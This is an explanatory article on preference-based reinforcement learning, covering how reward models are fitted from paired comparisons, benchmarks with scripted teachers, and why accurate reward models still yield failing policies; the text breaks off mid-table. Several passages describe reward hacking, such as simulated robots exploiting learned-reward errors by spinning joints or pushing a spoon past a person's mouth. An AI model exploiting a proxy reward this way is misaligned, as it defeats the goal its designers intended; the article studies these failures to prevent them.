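# Robustness and generalisation of reward models learned from human preferences in reinforcement learning

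## How a reward model is learned from preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, on a task for which nobody has written a numerical score. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and marks the better one in each. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict a reward for each state and action, and the agent trains to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The approach suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

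The reward model is also the weak point of the approach. Human judgements are expensive, so the model usually learns from a few hundred or a few thousand of them. It must score every state the agent reaches, including states unlike any the teacher has judged. If it scores a useless state too highly, training steers the agent there. Researchers working on robustness and generalisation try to prevent such errors, as well as errors caused by wrong labels or irrelevant changes in what the agent observes.

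### The preference loop

In reinforcement learning an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step t it receives a state sₜ, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot, and chooses an action aₜ, such as the torques on its joints. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinarily the environment then returns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), which is a single number, and moves to the next state. The return is the sum of these rewards from some step onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

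Rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The trained policy is only as good as the reward, and a hand-written reward often allows shortcuts that earn a high return without accomplishing the task.

In the preference-based version a learned estimate r̂ takes the place of r. The procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm stores the states and actions.
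2. The algorithm cuts segments out of this record, each a short run of consecutive steps, and selects pairs of them.
3. The teacher labels each pair: the left segment is better, the right one is better, or they are equally good. Pairs that the teacher cannot compare drop out of the data.
4. The algorithm fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the predicted rewards, its behaviour changes, and the loop starts again.

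Earlier researchers had tried this on small problems, with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, and their experiments set the form that later work has kept. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to train an agent that nearly matched one trained on the true reward, the simulator's built-in score. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect computer-generated labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged walker, for which human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

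### From choices to numbers

A choice between two clips is not yet a reward. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R̂₁ and R̂₂ for the sums of predicted rewards over the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

P = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)).

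The algorithm fits the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. For one pair the loss is

L = −[y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P)],

where (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred segment 1, (0, 1) if the teacher preferred segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 over segment 1 and to 1.0 over segment 2. Then exp(2.0) = 7.389 and exp(1.0) = 2.718, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is P = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731. If the teacher preferred segment 1, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, and the update widens the gap between the sums a little. If the teacher preferred segment 2, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and the update pushes the sums in the opposite direction, with a gradient almost three times as large.

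The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.731, so comparisons between segments of equal length carry no information about the absolute level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

A more serious problem is that each label applies to a whole segment, while the agent needs a reward at every step. A total reward of 2.0 over fifty steps could come from 0.04 at each step, or from 2.0 at one step and zero at the rest. Other labels narrow the possibilities, but when labels are few, many reward functions fit them equally well and differ on states outside the labelled clips. Asking about single frames would remove the ambiguity, but in the 2017 tests the model learned much less per label from single frames than from clips.

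### What PEBBLE added

Most later methods build on PEBBLE, an algorithm that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021 to learn more from each label and each step of experience.

Before the teacher labels anything, PEBBLE trains the policy to produce varied behaviour. A new policy moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give the teacher little to choose between. During this exploration phase, the agent receives an internal reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. The reward is higher in thinly visited regions, so the agent spreads out and the first clips the teacher sees differ from one another. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark paper from the same group, used 10,000 steps for this phase.

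The policy then learns off-policy, which means it can learn from old experience as well as new. The 2017 algorithm used on-policy methods, which discard experience after training on it. These methods cope better with a changing reward but need far more interaction with the environment. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them. The stored rewards would become inconsistent after a few updates to the reward model, because they came from different versions of it. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the predicted reward of every stored transition whenever the reward model changes. This relabelling does not change the teacher's labels.

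PEBBLE also trains an ensemble of three reward models instead of one. Disagreement sampling draws a large batch of candidate pairs, computes the variance of the three predicted preference probabilities for each pair, and sends the pairs with the highest variance to the teacher. If the predictions for a pair are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, another label would probably add little information, whereas predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 show that the existing labels leave the preference uncertain.

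Selecting pairs by disagreement is older than PEBBLE. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. *PEBBLE* tested it as one of three schemes, but by default picked the pairs whose predicted outcome was most uncertain. Disagreement later became the usual setting. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) both ran PEBBLE with it, as did the benchmark paper. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and outcome uncertainty both beat random selection, while a rule that picked pairs for variety did not.

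When selecting queries, *UBP2* (2026) favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. It also uses a learned model of the environment to plan towards informative behaviour instead of waiting for the policy to reach it by chance. On most of the tasks tested, it succeeded earlier than methods without such planning.

### The simulated tasks

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collections of simulated tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of physics tasks with a common scoring scheme. All but one of the tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a standard episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. Preference-based work mostly uses the locomotion tasks. Cheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner whose reward is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. Walker is a two-dimensional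 biped that earns reward for keeping its torso upright and, in the walk and run versions, for forward speed as well. Quadruped, a four-legged robot, was added in the later version of the suite described in *dm_control* (2020).

The manipulation tasks come from *Meta-World* (2019), which presented 50 of them for one simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Its designers meant it for agents that learn many tasks together, but researchers who study preference-based learning generally train on one task at a time. They report the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

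Meta-World results may also rest on different versions of the reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set had at some point overwritten the original one without documentation. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward rises to about 1,200 per step, while the new one is at most 10. This matters more than usual in preference-based work because the simulator's reward also produces the preference labels.

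### B-Pref and its scripted teachers

Testing dozens of algorithm variants on human labels would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead use a scripted teacher, a program that reads the true reward of both segments and answers accordingly. The agent never sees the true reward itself. Before 2021 the scripted teacher was normally perfect, which people are not. B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published that year, made the errors part of the test. It has two locomotion tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two manipulation tasks (Button Press and Sweep Into), and six teachers:

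| Teacher | How it labels a pair | Setting in B-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with more true reward | No errors |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither segment earns much | Threshold: a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment | Weight shrinks by 10% for each step back in time |
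| Equal | Calls a near-tie a tie | Same threshold as skip, applied to the difference |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, then sometimes flips the answer | 10% of labels |
| Noisy | Draws the answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probability under the true reward | Rationality constant β = 1 |

The rationality constant β multiplies the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 0 the teacher chooses between the two segments at random, and as β grows its choices approach the oracle's. The original paper calls the noisy teacher "Stoc", short for stochastic. Metcalf and colleagues use the names in the table, but their skip teacher discards a random 10% of pairs, regardless of what the segments contain.

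The noisy teacher errs mainly on close calls. If the true rewards of two segments differ by 1, it picks the worse one 27% of the time, and if they differ by 5, less than 1% of the time. A fifty-step segment in the Control Suite can earn anything from 0 to 50, so this teacher nearly always labels obvious pairs correctly. The mistake teacher flips one label in ten however large the difference in reward, even when one robot is walking and the other is lying on its back. The myopic teacher errs systematically because it gives more weight to later steps. In a fifty-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

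Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 algorithm with all six simulated teachers. PEBBLE did better in most settings, and much better on manipulation tasks. Both often did poorly with the mistake and noisy teachers. On Quadruped, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which suggests that forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips can do harm even when the choice is technically correct. Each teacher has at most one flaw, but a real person may be tired, inconsistent and short-sighted at once. The benchmark is therefore better for isolating the effect of one kind of error than for predicting how well a method will work with people.

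### Normalised return

Returns on different tasks are hard to compare, so most papers report a normalised return, which is the true reward earned by a policy trained on the learned reward divided by the true reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward. If the first policy earns 600 per episode and the second earns 900, the normalised return is 0.67. The value can exceed 1 because a learned reward sometimes guides training better than the true reward does. For Meta-World, B-Pref uses the success rate instead.

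The definition varies between papers. Lee and colleagues divide one average return by the other once training has converged. Metcalf and colleagues compute the ratio at each point in training and average the ratios, so a policy that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up just as good.

By this second measure, the performance of PEBBLE, a baseline in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, depends heavily on the label budget, the number of labels a method may use in one run. With 500 labels from an oracle teacher, PEBBLE reached 0.74 on Walker's walking task, 0.56 on Quadruped's and 0.86 on Cheetah's running task. With 50 labels, the figures fell to 0.21, 0.38 and 0.35. Every label was correct, so the drop came only from having fewer labels. Fifty labels cover at most a hundred segments of fifty steps each, which add up to 5,000 steps, or five episodes. Manipulation tasks need far more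 labels. On Button Press, PEBBLE reached only 0.37 with 2,500 labels and 0.66 with 10,000.

### Four demands on a reward model

Researchers use the words "generalisation" and "robustness" for several different demands, and a method can meet one of them and fail another.

Accuracy on unseen segments is the easiest property of a reward model to check. Researchers hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the model predicts the teacher's choice, although high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of a preference as well as its direction, measured both reward model accuracy and policy performance. It used 5,000 labelled pairs per run, 1,000 of them for validation, on three locomotion tasks and a simulated motorway merge. On these tasks, more accurate reward models generally led to better policies.

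Held-back pairs normally come from the same behaviour as the training pairs. As the policy improves, it reaches states that neither set contains, a change known as distribution shift, and the reward model has to be accurate there too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, some agents in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the labels. New labels collected during training reduce this problem, which is why the process repeats in a loop, but a small labelling budget allows few of them.

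A finished reward model should also be able to train a new policy from scratch. During the loop, the reward model and the policy develop together, and the teacher can correct errors as they appear. A new policy takes a different route through the environment, and the teacher no longer corrects the reward model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that learned rewards can fail this test, and that the severity depends on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on rewards that its method had corrected with feedback, and got near-optimal behaviour in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer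 than the policies used during the correction.

The last demand is tolerance of imperfect labels and of changes in what the agent observes. B-Pref's teachers make random errors, but real datasets also contain people who disagree with each other and with themselves. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that a single reward model averages these conflicting signals, so they combine several specialised ones. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model directly to the true reward, not to preferences, in a simple grid world. The model's outputs closely matched the true reward in the training environment, but it had picked up on a different cue, and its outputs were wrong in altered versions of the environment. The agent still behaved well in one of these versions by luck, but in another the learned reward would have sent it to an object that destroys the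 goal, for a true return of zero. B-Pref does not include a test of this kind. Lee and colleagues say they did not explore robustness to new dynamics or new starting states, and their tasks use joint and position readings, not images.

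## Why accurate preference prediction is not enough

A reward model can correctly predict almost every comparison in a test set and still produce a policy that fails at the task. Comparisons never determine the reward completely, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highest, including states that the model scores wrongly.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding a constant at every step changes both segments' total reward by the same amount.

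Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm when all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount, but it can do great harm when episodes end early. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a grid world in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the learned reward is higher by 2 at every step, each step has a reward of +1, and the best policy stays away from the goal for as long as it can. The preferences between equally long segments are identical in both cases. Most benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the episode length. Christiano and colleagues had another reason to fix it. An episode that ends when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint about the task that did not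 come from the teacher.

Even error-free preference labels can fail to show which action is better, because they rank outcomes without measuring the differences between them. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A teacher who compares outcomes and never errs would give the same labels in both cases, ranking the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. Labels from a teacher who errs more often on close calls contain more information, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference.

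Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment, provided that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the teacher compares fragments of every length. Noise-free comparisons determine much less, mainly the order of the fragments. With unlimited data, B-Pref's oracle is therefore less informative than its noisy teacher. With a few hundred labels, however, the harm from the teacher's errors generally outweighs the information they provide. Even infinite data do not determine the rewards of transitions that are impossible in the training environment. If the reward model is later used in an environment with different physics, its outputs for the new transitions can be arbitrary.

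With a realistic number of labels, the largest problem is that many features vary together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. In every labelled pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that responds only to colour fits all the labels, and so does one that responds only to size. The two models disagree when the large box is blue and the small one is red.

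### How training finds the errors

The learned reward at any state is the true reward plus an error. The error is usually small where labels are plentiful, but elsewhere it can be large in either direction. Training steers the policy away from states whose scores are too low, which may cause it to miss some good behaviour, and towards states whose scores are too high.

Even if a reward model's errors average zero, they do not cancel out when a policy searches for the state with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar states each have a true reward of 0.2, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest predicted reward among them will be about 1.2. If the best familiar state has a true reward of 0.9 and the model scores it correctly, the policy will leave it for an unfamiliar state whose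 true reward is 0.2. A test on randomly chosen states would show no bias, because the errors average out across them.

McKinney and colleagues trained a reward model in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The policy trained alongside the reward model stayed there, so the labelled clips showed little of the outside room, and the model gave spuriously high rewards to some states in that room. When the researchers froze the reward model and trained new policies on it, some did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When they averaged five reward models instead of using one, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The averaged rewards varied less outside the training data, so the spuriously high rewards were lower.

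On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, McKinney and colleagues also varied how long the policy trained during reward learning, while keeping the number of labels fixed. A policy trained for 8 million steps ran better than one trained for 1 million, but its reward model was worse at training new policies. The labelled clips from the longer runs showed mostly good running. The researchers suspect that this made the reward model a poor guide for a new policy, which has to pass through many bad states before it runs well.

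*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a formal definition of the failure. A proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the states that some reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

J(π, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true),

where J is the expected return. The correlation is a fact about the reference policy's states, and optimisation moves the agent to other states. Accuracy on held-back comparisons has the same limitation.

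### Accurate reward models on three tasks

The most detailed study of the problem is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023). It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but produces poor behaviour when a policy is trained to maximise it.

Their three main tasks all use simulated robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave trajectories of widely varying quality. A scripted teacher compared every pair among 324 trajectories, giving 52,326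 error-free preferences. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories.

The input included everything needed to work out the true reward. After fitting the reward model, Tien and colleagues froze it and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. They compared this policy with one trained for just as long on the true reward, averaging over three runs:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
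|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| True return, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
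| Learned return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one in all three tasks. The fault therefore lies in the learned reward, not in policy training, because a policy that had simply been trained badly would have had a low learned return as well.

More preference data did not reliably improve performance. On Reacher, increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The success rate on Feeding rose from 0.06 to 0.60, but on Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 0.01.

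On HalfCheetah, the reward learned from 780 preferences again scored the worse policy higher. But with 52,326 preferences, the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward higher, 816 against 191. The policy trained on the learned reward still did poorly, but this time the cause was policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly as an input. Much of the evidence for later methods comes from running and walking tasks with similarly simple rewards, so it may understate the problem.

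### How the feeding robot goes wrong

The Feeding error is easiest to follow along a single axis, from the space in front of the person's face through the mouth to the back of the head. One of the model's inputs is the spoon's position minus the mouth's position on this axis, which is negative when the spoon is in front of the mouth, zero when it is at the mouth and positive when it is behind it.

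1. The true reward falls with the distance to the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. It should rise as the input climbs to zero and fall once the input becomes positive.
2. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approach from the front. In these data a larger value of the input almost always means a better position.
3. The reward model learns this simpler pattern and gives more reward for a larger value throughout. It has learned the signed difference where it needed the absolute distance.
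4. The test trajectories also approach from the front, so the model ranks 97.6% of the test pairs correctly.
5. The new policy moves the spoon to the mouth and finds that the predicted reward keeps rising beyond it. It pushes the spoon on towards the back of the head.

The true reward is about −10 at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 at 10 centimetres behind it. The learned reward is the same at the first two positions but about 10 at the third. Comparisons between positions in front of the mouth cannot distinguish the two functions.

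Tien and colleagues traced this error with gradient saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. The gradient for the spoon's position stayed positive along the whole path, but in a correct model it would change sign at the mouth.

On Reacher, the maps showed a small positive gradient for the speed of the arm's joints. The true reward does not depend on speed, but fast states in the training data happened to have slightly higher rewards. The effect was small at the speeds in the data, but the new policy folded the arm and spun it far faster, so the small gradient added up to a large predicted reward. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target. On Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch, partly because the model rewarded the movement of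 two joints in itself.

### Measuring the error and the shift

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it is slow and can mislead. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and looks perfect, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the worst outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced this example along with Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that compares two reward functions directly.

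The difficulty is that two rewards can have different values at every step and still lead to the same best policy. This is the case if one is a positive multiple of the other. It is also the case if they differ by potential shaping, an added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ the next one and Φ any function of the state. Over a whole episode these terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. EPIC removes the shaping first by converting each reward R to a standard form:

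C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The expectation E is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping term in R also appears in the expectation with the opposite sign and drops out. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

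D_EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposed ones and 0.707 for uncorrelated ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit holds only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimised policies make. It is also loose, because it includes a factor of 16 / (1 − γ), which equals 1,600 for a typical discount factor of 0.99.

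Tien and colleagues used this dependence on coverage to diagnose poor generalisation. They computed the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. A model that is close to the true reward on the first set but far from it on the second has failed to generalise.

They measured the distribution shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, D_KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In this case, p describes the states and actions in the reward model's training data, and q describes those of the new policy. Neither has a known formula, so the researchers took 50 trajectories from each and trained a classifier to tell them apart.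 The classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, estimates log(p(x)/q(x)). Because the divergence is asymmetric, they added both directions, D_KL(p‖q) + D_KL(q‖p).

Both measures have weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standard form evaluates rewards on randomly combined states and actions, many of them far from the training data, where a learned reward is inaccurate. The KL figures depend on how well the classifier trains, so they are more useful for comparing similar experiments than as absolute values.

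### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the size of the network and the labels.

A distractor feature is an input with no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, the distractors are the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, since the true reward depends only on the distance between the tip and the target and on the force applied. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. On Itch Scratching, removing distractors reduced the KL divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. It did not help on Feeding, because the main error there concerns the spoon's position, which is a necessary input to the reward model. Methods that remove distractors automatically can therefore solve only part of the problem.

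Performance improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. On Reacher, performance with that dataset rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 preferences, larger networks did worse.

To study label noise, the researchers used four of B-Pref's imperfect teachers (noisy, myopic, skip and mistake). Test accuracy stayed high while policy performance dropped sharply. With the noisy and skip teachers, accuracy was at least as high as with the oracle, but the policies were far worse. The noisy teacher had mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. More data from this teacher made the result worse, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had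 learned from less data. Later methods try to limit such damage, for example by bounding the reward differences a model can learn.

In the last of these experiments, the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and the success rate was 0.04. A policy without this information still reached 0.99 when it trained on the true reward, so the missing input harmed the reward model rather than the control of the arm. With all the relevant inputs, the learned reward gave a success rate of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the same task in the main comparison. This gap suggests that results on Feeding vary a lot with the set-up or the random seed.

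The EPIC distances to the true reward were:

| Experiment | Reward model | On its training data | On states from policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| | Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Label noise (Feeding) | Oracle labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| | Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Hidden inputs (Feeding) | All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| | Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

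The network-size result is the most striking, because the larger network's reward has a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward on the training data but zero on the states from policy training. The label-noise result is similar but much weaker, since all four distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97. With noise, the KL divergence rose from 4.7 to 13.2 on Feeding with distractors but fell slightly on Reacher with the largest dataset. When the food was hidden, the KL divergence was 45.7, against 4.7 with all the inputs. In that case the reward model was already far from the true reward on its own training data, so a check before policy training would have detected the failure.

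None of these changes worked for Itch Scratching. A successful scratch requires contact near the target, a minimum distance from the previous point of contact and limited force. The model had all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

These experiments show that misidentification can occur even with abundant, error-free labels, but not how common it is, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks on which it appears. A scripted teacher, rather than a human, provided all the labels and compared whole trajectories instead of the short segments usual in preference-based learning. Most of the data also came from a noisy expert before the new policy was trained, whereas PEBBLE and similar algorithms collect labels as the policy learns.

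### Staying near the labels or adding new ones

If the errors lie outside the training data, one remedy is to keep the policy close to that data. Tien and colleagues subtracted from the learned reward a penalty that grew with the estimated KL divergence. They tried four penalty strengths, but none helped, and performance got worse. The classifier that estimated the divergence was fixed during policy training, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as those of the reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that penalising the difference between the new policy's states and actions and those of a reference policy raised the true return in every environment tested.

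The other remedy is to label the new behaviour. Once the feeding robot has moved the spoon behind the head, a teacher can compare that clip with one in which the spoon stops at the mouth. The label contradicts the signed difference, so the next version of the reward model has to lower its score for the far side. This works only if the algorithm shows the teacher such a clip. PEBBLE's replay buffer also contains much behaviour that the policy no longer produces, and labelling it may do little to improve the current policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore proposes choosing pairs from the policy's recent trajectories, a change of about 20 lines of code.

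In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tested the effect of adding new labels during training, starting from the reward model and policy learned from the original data. In each round they recorded ten new trajectories, had the scripted teacher compare them with one another and with all the old ones, and then trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds the reward model still had very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. This conflicts with Christiano and colleagues' finding that labelling throughout training helped. One difference is that Tien and colleagues began with a reward model that was already wrong and a large set of old comparisons consistent with it, while in the 2017 experiments labels were collected on the policy's current behaviour almost from the start.

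Choosing comparisons carefully may matter as well as collecting more of them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with deliberate false cues. In some of them the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent stops at the goal in the recordings, still water predicts success, and a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Their method picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would be most informative, then derives many preferences from that place. It chooses from a fixed collection of trajectories, so it adds no new behaviour. On a task with lava to avoid, the method raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five runs learned to reward the false cue. It had the highest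 average on four of the other five tasks, but with so few runs the statistical evidence was weak.

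## Altering images and penalising changes in predicted reward

Labelling takes a teacher's time, but state augmentation can produce more training data from existing labels by making altered copies of observed states. If a teacher prefers one clip of a walking robot to another, slightly blurring the wall behind the robot should not change the preference, so the blurred clips can keep the original label. The idea comes from image recognition, where a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a small shift or a change of colour.

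Altering an image is more likely to change the correct reward than the correct name for an object in it. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right. Rotating the image makes the agent appear to move in another direction, so the original reward may be wrong. Which alterations are safe depends on the task, and in preference-based learning nobody has defined the task in advance.

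*A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) uses motion to decide which parts of an image matter. The method is for reward models that receive camera images instead of joint readings, where preference-based learning is much weaker. In experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, PEBBLE with 500 labels had a normalised return of 0.74 on Walker's walking task when it learned from joint readings, but only 0.11 from images. Like SURF, an earlier extension of PEBBLE, the method makes altered copies of the data, but SURF makes them by cropping segments in time.

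### From two frames to an altered segment

Verma and Kambhampati divide the pixels of an image into content, which the task requires, and style, which adds nothing to it. Nobody tells the algorithm which pixels are which. It assumes that pixels belong to the content if they change when the agent acts, and finds them by comparing each frame Iₜ with the frame before it. The result is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image:

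Mₜ(x, y) = 1 if Iₜ(x, y) ≠ Iₜ₋₁(x, y), and 0 otherwise.

Ideally, the mask would combine the differences between the current frame and every frame that could have led to it in a single action. That would take a lot of exploration and storage, so the method uses only the frame that actually came before.

The next step blurs part of the frame:

φ(Iₜ) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − Mₜ) + G(Iₜ, σ) ⊙ Mₜ.

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. G(Iₜ, σ) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights fall with distance, and a larger σ strengthens the blur by making them fall more slowly. The formula keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and uses the blurred one where the mask is 1.

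The blurring method comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017). To find out which parts of the screen a game-playing agent relies on, they blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. They chose a blur because it removes detail without adding much, whereas a grey square would introduce a new colour and new edges. Verma and Kambhampati use this measurement in training. They blur the parts of the image that should not matter and penalise the reward model if its predicted reward changes.

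The altered frames then form a new segment. From the original segment (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ), the method makes

τ_σ = (s₀, φ(s₁), φ(s₂), …, φ(sₙ)).

The first frame stays unchanged because the segment contains no earlier frame to compare it with. Repeating the procedure with other values of σ gives several altered copies of the segment, and each keeps the label the teacher gave the original.

### A five-pixel example

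In a simple example, a camera image is a single row of five pixels. A bright object with value 9 moves one pixel to the left, while a goal marker with value 5 stays at the right-hand end. The blur replaces each pixel's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, counting pixels beyond the edges as zero.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
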